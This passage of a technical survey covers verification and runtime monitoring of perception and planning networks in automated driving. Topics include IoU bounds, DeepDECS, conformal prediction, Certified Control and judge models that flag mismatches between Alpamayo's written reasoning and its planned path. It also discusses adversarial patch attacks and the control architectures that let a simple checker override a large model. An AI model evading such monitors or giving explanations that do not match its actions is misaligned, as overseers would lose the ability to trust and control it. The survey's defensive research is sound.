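Dividing the argument into separate claims makes it easier to see which of them a weak result affects. For example, the monitor's rejections of the road worker undermine the claim that SMIRK finds pedestrians whatever their appearance, but not the claim about ghost braking.

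### Why detectors are harder to verify than classifiers

A classifier returns a single label, but a detector returns a list of boxes. A disturbance can move a box, lower its confidence, change its label or create a box where there is no object.

Detectors also tend to predict several boxes for one object, so a program removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppose a well-placed box has a confidence of 0.81 and a badly placed box overlapping it has a confidence of 0.80. If a disturbance lowers the first score by 0.02, the program keeps the badly placed box instead. The final position jumps, although the network's own outputs have barely changed. Whenever the possible ranges of two scores overlap, a verifier has to allow for either box being kept, and with hundreds of boxes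 the number of possible outcomes grows quickly.

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. SMIRK's tests require at least 0.5.

### Bounding the overlap

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary verifier to compute a range for each edge of the predicted box, then calculate the lowest IoU that those ranges allow.

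Interval arithmetic does the second step badly. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the prediction matches it exactly until a disturbance moves each edge by up to one pixel:

| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the predicted box | 8 × 18 = 144 | 12 × 22 = 264 |
| Shared area | 8 × 18 = 144 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Total area covered | 200 + 144 − 200 = 144 | 200 + 264 − 144 = 320 |
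| IoU | 144 / 320 = 0.45 | 200 / 144 = 1.39 |

The upper limit on the IoU is impossible, and the lower limit is too low to prove an IoU of 0.5. The lower limit divides the overlap for the smallest box by the union for the largest, and no single box has both.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this by showing that IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position and falls when it moves away. The worst case therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. Here the smallest box is the worst, with an IoU of 144/200 = 0.72, so the proof succeeds.

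This second step is exact and takes little computation, but it depends on the edge ranges from the first, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the network must not be too large. They used two small networks that each return a single box, so there were no duplicates to remove. One locates a handwritten digit and the other a runway in a 256 by 256 pixel image. Each pixel could change independently by up to 0.002, about half of one brightness level out of 255. For the runway, a brightness change shared by all pixels could be ten times as large. *COMMIT* (2024) derives a similar bound for three-dimensional boxes, which can also rotate, in systems that combine several sensors.

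An IoU of 0.5 is a weak guarantee for a car that has to avoid the whole object. The object could still be twice as wide as the predicted box, with all the extra width on one side. A planner that enlarges the box around its centre would have to triple its width to be certain of covering the object. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) compares a formally derived enlargement of this kind with the enlargement that YOLOv5s needed on simulated road images.

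### The YOLO benchmark

VNN-COMP, the verification competition, includes an object detection benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues describe its network as a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of the main image-processing layers. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark and trained the network adversarially, so the benchmark combines robust training with verification. The network divides each 52 by 52 pixel image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes in total, with 25 numbers each.

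The property holds if, for every permitted disturbance, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. The box can differ from one disturbance to another. Suppose one box fails only when the image gets darker and another only when it gets brighter. At least one of them always reports the object, so the property holds, but a verifier that examines each box separately cannot prove it.

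For emergency braking, this property would help rule out missed pedestrians but not ghost braking, since it permits any number of extra boxes. It also doesn't guarantee that the correct box remains after duplicates are removed, because a badly placed box with a higher score could displace it.

Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark again for 2026. A 752 by 480 pixel image from SMIRK's camera has about 130 times as many input values as an image in the benchmark. A pedestrian 1.75 m tall and 80 m away is about 20 pixels high in the camera image, and would be only about two pixels high if the image were shrunk to a height of 52 pixels.

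Sampling can handle larger networks but gives a weaker guarantee. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) offers a mode that runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set and computes limits that should contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. The computing time depends on how long each run takes, whatever the network's design. However, an attacker would look for the rare inputs whose outputs fall outside these limits. The method suits sensor noise better, provided the random samples resemble the noise on the road.

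### Robust training for larger networks

Engineers can still use adversarial training on detectors that no verifier can handle. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests how well training against one attack protects against others. The researchers retrained YOLOv8, a later detector in the same family, to find stop signs in images altered by an attack. They trained four versions, each on 416 images altered by a different attack, and tested each version on the other three attacks. They trained a fifth version on a mixture of all four. The amount of protection varied with the attack.

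*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, two large networks that turn camera images into a planned path. The measure is a driving score in the CARLA simulator, which depends on the whole drive and not only on detection:

| Network | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
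| UniAD | 39.42% | 37.91% | 38.86% |
| VAD | 37.72% | 25.64% | 26.87% |

The attack lowered UniAD's performance by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. VAD lost 12 points, and the training recovered about a tenth of them. The paper concludes that the training nearly restored the original performance, which is a fair description of UniAD but not of VAD.

A monitor can also look for attacks, such as printed patches that make objects disappear from a detector's output. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) evaluates a check for these patches. The check caught 95% of attacked frames when the patch was near full size but only 52% when the patch was smaller, though smaller patches also do less harm.

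For the large patches, 83% of alarms were genuine. This figure and the reported accuracy of 88% imply that about half the test frames were under attack and that the false alarm rate was about 19%. If one frame in 10,000 contained such a patch on real roads, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be genuine. Such a monitor is useful only if the response to a false alarm does little harm. Emergency braking would be too drastic, but extra processing of the image might be acceptable.

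### Confidence estimates in automated parking

SMIRK's monitor checks one object at a time and outputs yes or no. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead estimates how reliable a car's detector is in the current conditions. The paper's example is automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out and the car finds a space by itself.

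The analysis starts from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traces its causes back to conditions the car can measure. These include light, rain, fog, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. Each condition has numerical ranges. For example, the worst of five fog levels means visibility below 60 m.

A Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, combines these conditions with evidence about the training data, the detector's robustness and the quality of its tests. While the car drives, sensor readings update the graph, which returns an expected reliability and a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose the detector works correctly 98% of the time in clear air and 80% in fog, and the sensors indicate a 70% chance of fog. The expected reliability is

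0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.854,

with a standard deviation of 0.08 because the car isn't sure about the fog. If a better reading confirms the fog, the estimate falls to 0.80 and that source of uncertainty disappears.

The estimate can only be as accurate as the probabilities in the graph. It also describes conditions rather than objects, so on a clear day it would stay high even if the detector failed to recognise a person in unfamiliar clothes.

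Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulated drives to learn the limits of safe operation. The example rules in their paper show why someone has to check the result. One rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the limits in certain light, while the next allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain isn't too heavy. In heavier rain, the rules allow driving when visibility is below about 2.6 km and forbid it when visibility is better.

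The parking system has a simpler safe response than SMIRK. Its safety requirement is that a moving car must not hit a pedestrian, so the car can meet it by stopping whenever confidence is low. An unnecessary stop in a car park causes little more than a delay, but on a country road at 70 km/h it is one of the two hazards that SMIRK has to avoid.

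## Predicting driver attention and choosing when to warn

SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver when its monitor raises an alarm, which helps only if the driver is watching the road. In a level 3 car, the driver may be reading or using a phone when the car alerts them to take over. Safe-SCAD, a research project of the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of York, prototyped a system designed to keep drivers alert enough to take over.

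Sensors record the driver's eye movements and heart rate, along with the car's speed and position in the lane. From these data, a neural network predicts how the driver would respond to a request to take over and classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A conventional program, the controller, then chooses among warnings that the driver can see, hear or feel. It should warn often enough that the driver doesn't stay distracted, but not so often that the warnings become a nuisance.

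The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* presents this as a problem of combining two kinds of verification. A network verifier can prove that a prediction is stable, but this does not prove that the trip is safe. Conventional verification can analyse only the controller, not the network that informs it. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) connects the two by measuring how often the network is wrong.

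### From checks to a controller

Their method, DeepDECS, starts with a trained network and one or more checks that are fast enough to run on live predictions. They used two:

- The confidence check passes if the network gives its chosen class a probability of at least 0.8. They first calibrate the network, which brings its stated probabilities closer to how often it is right.
- The robustness check passes if no input within a distance of 0.05 would change the predicted class. It uses the method of Leino and colleagues, which limits how fast each class score can change.

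Calinescu and colleagues call both of these verification, but only the robustness check proves anything. Its guarantee depends on how the inputs are scaled, because a distance of 0.05 combines changes in heart rate, steering angle and other quantities with different units.

The next step is to run the network and the checks on labelled test data and sort the predictions by which checks they passed. Two checks give up to four groups. Each group gets its own confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network predicts each class for each true class. The counts become probabilities:

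p(j, v | k) = C_v[k, j] / N_k.

Here k is the true class, j is the predicted class and v is the check results. C_v[k, j] is the corresponding count in the matrix for the group with results v, and N_k is the number of test inputs of class k across all groups.

The designers also write a Markov model, which lists the possible states of the driver and car and gives a probability for each change of state. They first assume perfect information about the driver's attention, and a program then adds the network's error rates. In the finished model, the driver's true attention affects the risk, but the controller can use only the prediction and the check results.

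Finally, a search program generates controllers, and a model checker calculates the risk and nuisance of each from the Markov model. The program discards controllers that break the stated limits and keeps those with the best trade-offs between risk and nuisance.

### A worked example with two groups

Calinescu and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated robot that may meet another moving object on its way. Its network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to proceed or wait. With the confidence check alone, the test data gave these counts:

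| True situation | Check | Predicted collision | Predicted clear | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 | 93% |
| Clear | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 | 95% |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 | 89% |
| Clear | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 | 50% |

The test data contain 5,621 collision courses. The network predicted "clear" and passed the check on 180 of them, so the probability of this mistake is 3.2%.

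The model assumes that when another object is nearby, there is a 25% chance of a collision course. Combining this with the error rates gives the chance of a collision course after each kind of prediction:

| Prediction | Check | Share of predictions | Chance of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Passed | 44% | 1.8% |
| Clear | Failed | 16% | 9.6% |
| Collision | Failed | 27% | 46% |
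| Collision | Passed | 12% | 82% |

A controller that ignores the check can distinguish only two cases. The chance of a collision course is 3.9% when the prediction is "clear" and 57% when it is "collision".

Suppose the robot must reach its next waypoint without a collision at least 90% of the time. An object is nearby 80% of the time, and each wait takes five seconds. In a simplified version of the model, both controllers always proceed when the network predicts "clear". The controller without the check also proceeds after a random 33% of "collision" predictions to save time. The controller with the check always waits after a verified "collision" prediction and proceeds after 64% of the unverified ones, more than half of which are false. It waits 1.08 seconds on average, compared with 1.34 seconds for the controller without the check, and both have a 10% risk of a collision.

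Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse. The controller can ignore a useless check, and it can still use one that is usually wrong by doing the opposite of what it indicates. But the proof treats the error rates as exact. Each extra check divides the test data into smaller groups, which makes the estimated rates less reliable. If a group contains 30 inattentive drivers and the network misses three of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

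### Results for drivers

The driver data came from a driving simulator study. Besides the sensor readings, each record included the driver's gender, estimates of workload and stress, and any other task the driver was doing. Calinescu and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 15% for calibration and validation, and 25% for measuring the error rates.

An earlier version of the work, by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, gives the accuracy in each group. Every prediction that passed the robustness check also passed the confidence check, so there were only three groups. The figures are the shares of drivers in each true class that the network classified correctly:

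| Checks passed | Attentive | Semi-attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 88% | 72% | 90% |
| Confidence only | 86% | 35% | 26% |
| Neither | 35% | 37% | 61% |
| *All predictions* | 85% | 49% | 65% |

The most dangerous mistake is to classify an inattentive driver as attentive. This happened to 3% of inattentive drivers when the prediction passed both the confidence and robustness checks, but to 46% when it passed only the confidence check. High confidence alone is therefore a poor reason to withhold a warning. Slightly under half of the test data passed the robustness check.

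A failed confidence check itself suggests inattention, whichever class the network predicts. The rounded percentages imply that the check fails for at most about 4% of attentive drivers but for at least a quarter of inattentive ones.

Calinescu and colleagues limited the expected totals for a 45-minute trip to 100 risk points and 6,000 nuisance points. Two checks give 12 combinations of prediction and check results, and the controller can choose from eight sets of warnings for each. That makes about 69 billion possible controllers, so they searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far.

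To judge the results, they measured how far each set of controllers fell short of controllers that always know the driver's true state. A smaller distance is better:

| Checks available to the controller | Average distance from the ideal |
|---|---|
| None | 300.16 |
| Robustness | 77.85 |
| Confidence | 48.35 |
| Both | 40.78 |

Even the controllers in the first row account for the network's overall error rates. When Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers as if the network were always right, none met the two limits.

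The checks clearly help, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. Using both cut the average distance by 86% but increased hypervolume by only 8%. Hypervolume, another standard measure, is the area of risk and nuisance combinations that a set of controllers improves on. The genetic algorithm is random and finds only approximate solutions, so small differences, such as the one between the last two rows, may be due to chance.

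These results come from calculations with the Markov model. Calinescu and colleagues tested the robot's controllers in a simulator, but they report no test in which the driver controller warned real people.

### What the limits do not guarantee

The limits apply to the average across trips, so a controller can meet a limit of 100 risk points even if one trip in ten scores 500, provided the others average no more than 55.

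The model also draws an independent prediction error at every four-second step. The network misclassifies 35% of inattentive drivers. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 4.3%. But if the network consistently misclassifies certain people, perhaps because of their glasses or resting heart rate, the chance could be close to 35%, and those drivers might get no warning for a long time. The paper does not say whether any person's data appeared in both the training and test sets. If so, the network may be less accurate on new drivers than it was in the test.

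### A verifier that works as a monitor

The robustness check acts as a runtime monitor when it runs on live predictions. Most monitors in earlier sections trigger a fixed response, such as ignoring an object. Here, a failed check changes how much weight the controller gives the prediction, so a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary warning.

On an ordinary laptop, the confidence check took 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. Running both checks on the driver network took 110.2 milliseconds, less than 3% of the four seconds between predictions. Calinescu and colleagues also compare this time with the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation for level 3 cars allows for establishing that a driver is unavailable. Running both checks on every frame from a camera would be too slow.

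### Bounding perception error by vehicle state

The Safe-SCAD network chooses among three classes, but many perception networks estimate a continuous quantity, such as the car's position in its lane. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, verify systems of this kind with a controller that is already fixed:

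- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)
- yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ
- uₖ = h(yₖ)

Here xₖ is the vehicle's true state at step k, and yₖ is the network's estimate of g(xₖ), some part of that state, with error vₖ. The controller h turns the estimate into a command uₖ, and f describes how the vehicle moves. Engineers know f and h, so they only need to bound the error vₖ.

*Conformal prediction* computes this bound from held-out data. Given N recorded errors, a new error is at most the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of them with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest. The errors can follow any distribution, but the new and recorded errors must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability.

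The bound has to hold at every step of a drive. The simplest approach divides α equally among the steps. For 95% confidence over 50 steps, the bound at each step needs 99.9% confidence. This takes at least 999 recorded drives, and with exactly 999, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded there. The resulting bounds can be so loose that a safe system is impossible to verify.

Geng and colleagues observe that the error often depends on the vehicle's state, for instance because camera images blur at high speed. They therefore use a genetic algorithm to divide the possible states into regions and compute a separate bound for each region.

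An invented example shows the benefit. Let x be a car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and suppose the controller corrects half of the estimated distance at each step, so that

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.5(xₖ + vₖ) = 0.5xₖ − 0.5vₖ.

The car starts within 0.2 m of the centre and must stay within 0.4 m. The perception error is at most 0.1 m when the car is within 0.3 m of the centre, and at most 0.5 m further out.

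| Error bound used | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m everywhere | 0.2 m | 0.35 m | 0.425 m |
| Separate bound for each region | 0.2 m | 0.15 m | 0.125 m |

The proof fails at the second step with a single bound, but it succeeds with separate bounds because the car never reaches the region where the errors are large.

The regions also add work because, when the set of possible positions overlaps several of them, the verifier has to follow each case separately, and the number of cases can multiply at every step. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases, which saves time but makes the result less precise. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser distance readings. In both tests, it produced much smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier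 method that varies the error bound over time.

Their guarantee covers every step of a drive at a chosen confidence level, whereas the Safe-SCAD limits cover only averages. But a 95% guarantee still allows failures on 5% of drives, and those failures could all occur in the same conditions, such as low sun.

### Data that must resemble the road

Both methods measure the network's errors on held-out data, so neither needs a mathematical description of every image or driver the system might meet. Their guarantees therefore hold only if conditions on the road resemble those data. Calinescu and colleagues state that their test data must represent the operational design domain, and give a vision system trained in summer but used in winter as an example of a mismatch. Geng and colleagues assume that the starting states of all drives are drawn independently from the same distribution. Their recordings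 also depend on the controller in use, since a different controller would take the vehicle into different states.

The assumption is doubtful for Safe-SCAD, because people in a simulator know they can't be hurt and may pay attention differently on a real road.

To detect when road data no longer resemble the test data, Calinescu and colleagues suggest watching for check results that worsen over time. In the robot example, 59% of the test inputs passed the confidence check. If only 40% passed in use, engineers would know without labels that something had changed. But a steady pass rate would not show that the error rates were still correct. A related robot study, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), monitors the perception network over windows of data and uses redundancy to keep repairs to the network separate from its predictions.

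### What robust training should change

Calinescu and colleagues did not try robust training. For the robot, they added the robustness check to a network they had already trained normally, whereas Leino and colleagues train the network with the check in place. Training the driver network with the check in place should raise the share of its predictions that pass, which is just under half.

A higher pass rate would not necessarily improve the controller. The check is useful because the network is right much more often when its prediction passes. If training made the network stable on almost every input, including those it gets wrong, nearly all predictions would pass, and the check would do little to help the controller separate right predictions from wrong ones. A fair test would involve retraining the network, measuring the error rates again for predictions that pass and those that fail,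 and comparing the risk and nuisance of the resulting controllers.

Robust training would help the method of Geng and colleagues if it reduced the largest errors in the regions that the vehicle visits. It would widen the bounds if it made the network less accurate on ordinary inputs.

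## Independent safety checks around large driving models

Geng and colleagues knew the other parts of their loop, so they could treat the perception network as one source of error. With a large driving model, fewer parts are known, because one network turns camera images into a planned path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, has 10 billion weights, about 70 times as many as the VGG-16 classifier in the verification competition. Current verifiers cannot prove anything useful about a network of that size. Some designs therefore rely on a smaller component for the guarantee, which checks what the model proposes and overrides it if the check fails.

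### A simple controller that can take over

The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which runs two controllers side by side. One is capable but unverified, and can be a neural network. The other has a more limited job, such as braking within the lane, and is simple enough to verify. A monitor lets the capable controller drive only while the simple one could still prevent an accident.

Suppose the simple controller brakes at 6 m/s² and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. If the monitor runs every tenth of a second, the car covers another 2 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below 35.3 m. The proof covers the braking program and the check of the gap against this threshold, so it holds whatever the network does.

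Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. They also describe shielding, a milder intervention that rejects or modifies a single unsafe action and leaves the capable controller in charge. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

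Measuring the gap is the hard part in a car. If a neural network measures it, the proof still depends on that network. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents across a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't do all three, and give falling snow as an example. A simple monitor might brake whenever 10% of the readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, are too close. Snowflakes would set it off on an empty road, and it could miss a motorcycle, which might block less than 10% of the beams. Telling snowflakes from motorcycles takes more complex software, which is harder to verify.

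### Evidence that a simple program can check

In Certified Control, the main system does the difficult work and the monitor only does the checking. The main system must submit a certificate containing its proposed action and the sensor readings that show the action is safe. It can choose which readings to submit but can't alter them, because the sensor signs each one cryptographically.

For driving straight ahead, the certificate is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that nothing blocks the line from the sensor to that point. The main system removes the points it believes to be snow and arranges the rest in rows. The checker then confirms three things:

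- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The rows reach both edges of the lane and cover the required height.
- No gap between neighbouring points or rows is too large.

If the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, the checker rejects the certificate because of the hole left behind. This intervention is needed to keep the car from hitting the branch. The checker also rejects the certificate if the main system fails to remove actual snow, because some points are then too close, but that intervention is unnecessary.

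Suppose the checker allows 20 cm between points in a row, 10 cm between rows, and a deviation of 2 cm between a point and its row's stated height. According to Jackson and colleagues, a valid certificate then rules out any obstacle that is both wider than 20 cm and taller than 12 cm. The height should be 14 cm, because the deviation has to be counted twice. If the points in one row are all 2 cm too high and those in the row below are all 2 cm too low, an obstacle 13 cm tall fits between them. The automated prover could not have found this mistake, because the researchers used it only for points along a single line.

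The system was tested on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti standing in for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted the main system's certificates when the way ahead was clear, and rejected the certificate when the main system was deliberately made to ignore the cables. These tests were demonstrations, and no error rates were reported.

The checker has 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved by hand that it follows its specification. They compare this with 2,162 lines for the main system's part of the task. This comparison somewhat overstates the design's advantage, because 2,064 of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 were written for the task. The difference would be far larger with a real driving network.

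### What the checker takes on trust

A signature proves that a reading came from the lidar but not that it is correct, so the guarantee still depends on the lidar being accurate and on the brakes and low-level controller working properly. The test car did not yet sign its lidar points, but in a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points could take as little as 1.4 milliseconds.

The checker also needs the right stopping distance, which is longer on ice, and the right lane position. The certificate covers the space ahead at one moment, so it doesn't rule out a collision with an oncoming car that is still beyond the stopping distance. The sensor beams fan out and have to span the lane only at the stopping distance, so halfway there they may cover only half the lane's width.

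Lane position needs its own certificate, which contains a camera image and two proposed lane lines. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses conventional image processing to test whether they match markings in the image. Jackson and colleagues tried this on recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose lane detector is a neural network. The checker caught several wrong detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a production car. The researchers have not verified this checker.

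A bright reflection on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line to a camera. A third certificate adds lidar points to show that each line lies on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the checker rejected the false lane, but it had to rely on the main system's estimate of where the ground was.

Jackson and colleagues doubt that the approach suits end-to-end networks, because the main system must be able to justify its actions. This may be less of a problem than they suggest when the system only has to show that a path is clear. The checker doesn't depend on what produced the certificate, so a separate program could select the lidar points for the network's chosen path. A decision to give way at a junction would be much harder to support with a few sensor readings.

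### Two monitors and a fallback without AI

The Connected Dependability Cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, compares several perception systems instead of relying on evidence from one. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors.

The function monitor compares the objects found by several neural networks that use different sensors. It considers only a zone around the car that changes with speed and steering angle. If the networks' outputs differ too much on an object's class, distance or size, the system excludes the networks that differ from the majority. The anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data, and an alarm should switch the car to a simpler perception program. That program groups lidar points into clusters and applies fixed rules about shape and size, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders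 for pedestrians.

The researchers tried each monitor separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test they put a picture of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network found no vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks there was no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not determine which network was right. It would also miss any error that both networks made.

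In the other test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After retraining with the recorded images, the network recognised the person, and the monitor no longer triggered a stop. That is an improvement only if the rest of the system now brakes for the person, which the test does not show.

The study gives no error rates, and Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to the simpler program. If that program uses a rule that recognizes pedestrians as upright cylinders, it might miss the person on the road who triggered the switch.

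### Comparing a model's reasoning with its path

Alpamayo 1.5 produces a short written explanation with each planned path, such as "keep lane" or "slow down for the red light". A monitor can check whether the path matches the explanation. A contradiction between them is a warning sign even if the explanation isn't the real cause of the decision.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from simulated scenes based on real drives. They rejected 50 explanations as unreliable, usually because they mentioned something that wasn't in the scene. Of the remaining 100 paths, 26 did not match their explanations.

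They tested nine monitor configurations on these 100 pairs. One uses fixed rules to compare the text with the path. The other eight use a model, the judge, to score the match. Four of these give the judge only the car's planned positions and speeds, and the other four, called "lane-aware", add the car's position relative to the lane on a map. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were real mismatches, recall is the share of mismatches caught, and F₁ combines the two.

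| Monitor and judge | Precision | Recall | F₁ | Median delay | Unsafe paths caught (of 9) | Alarms on safe paths (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.002 s | 2 | 20 |
| Path only, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 27.2 s | 6 | 44 |
| Path only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 2.91 s | 5 | 30 |
| Path only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 | – | 5 | 28 |
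| Path only, Jev 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.093 s | 6 | 43 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 30.5 s | 7 | 32 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 3.75 s | 7 | 21 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | – | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.102 s | 7 | 38 |

Lane information improved the results for every judge, mostly by preventing false alarms on bends. In one case, the text said to nudge left, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. The car had moved left within its lane.

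Alpamayo plans a new path every tenth of a second. Of the judges Yu and colleagues timed, only Jev 1.14 came close to matching that rate. It returns probabilities instead of writing text, and its lane-aware version had the lowest F₁ of the four. With DeepSeek as the judge, a car at 50 km/h would travel 52 m before the monitor returned a result. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge.

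People rated 7 of the 26 paths that did not match their explanations unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that did (3%). The best configuration raised 25 alarms and caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, whereas 25 random alarms would catch about two. A simple monitor that checks for other road users within two seconds' travel caught four and raised 33 false alarms. But nine unsafe paths is a very small sample, and this kind of monitor is not meant to detect the two that matched their explanations.

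To find more unsafe paths, the researchers ran the model on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and kept 15 unsafe paths with reliable explanations. Ten of these did not match the text. The monitors with a judge typically flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, and the two-second monitor flagged 4. This set contains no safe paths, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

Yu and colleagues also removed unreliable explanations by hand before testing the monitors. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the original 150 pairs came with such explanations. A car would need to detect them automatically. Judging them is hard even for people, since a second reviewer agreed on only 13 of 19 candidates for the hazardous set.

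Certified Control keeps its checker small enough to prove correct, while most of these monitors depend on another large model. These monitors could still help engineers choose which drives to review. Even the best configuration raised false alarms on 20% of safe paths, which is far too many for emergency braking. With the Qwen judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

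### What NVIDIA and Waymo have put on the road

The production systems combine a large model with separate checks, but most of the information about them comes from the companies. NVIDIA says its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with an end-to-end driving network. It calls the car's driving functions "Level 2++", an industry label for driver assistance that a person must still supervise, so the driver remains an additional safeguard.

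NVIDIA's wider safety system, Halos, covers chips, operating software and testing as well as checks on the driving model. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Alpamayo as paired with independent safety checks. NVIDIA (2026) adds that Halos includes a conventional active-safety system as a guardrail for reasoning models. The company plans to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027.

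The network in such a car may differ from the one Yu and colleagues tested. IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) explains that developers use the Alpamayo models as teachers to train smaller models for the vehicle. A smaller model may make different mistakes, so it would need its own tests.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains smaller models from larger ones. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a separate validation layer in the car that checks the paths the main driving model generates. In a later post, Waymo (2026) calls this layer "AI-based" and says that it monitors every proposed path. Separating the check from the main model is still useful, but if the checker is a neural network, it needs its own evidence of safety. The argument for a small, provable checker doesn't automatically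 apply to it.

NVIDIA counts more than 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and 22,000 platform safety monitors in its vehicle work. These totals cover far more than the check on the driving model, so they can't be compared directly with Certified Control's 32 lines. But they show how much software surrounds such a check in practice, and the check depends on some of that software.

Outside evidence is more limited. The CLA won a top award from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, but Euro NCAP's ratings cover crash protection and active safety features, not how often the conventional system catches the network's mistakes. An accredited laboratory inspects how other companies use Halos, but it belongs to NVIDIA.

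Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of NVIDIA's European self-driving projects yet runs as a full commercial service on public roads. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) presents Waymo's description of its architecture as an attempt to build trust after its cars were involved in the deaths of several pets. To judge the safety checks, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous paths the checks stop, how many they miss and how often they intervene unnecessarily.

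### Shared sensors and dangerous stops

The strongest argument for these designs is that they don't require trust in the network. If the checker is correct and its assumptions are true, the property it checks holds however large or strange the network is. The proof also remains valid when the network is updated. Evidence from driving is harder to carry over to an updated network, and it takes a long time to collect. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

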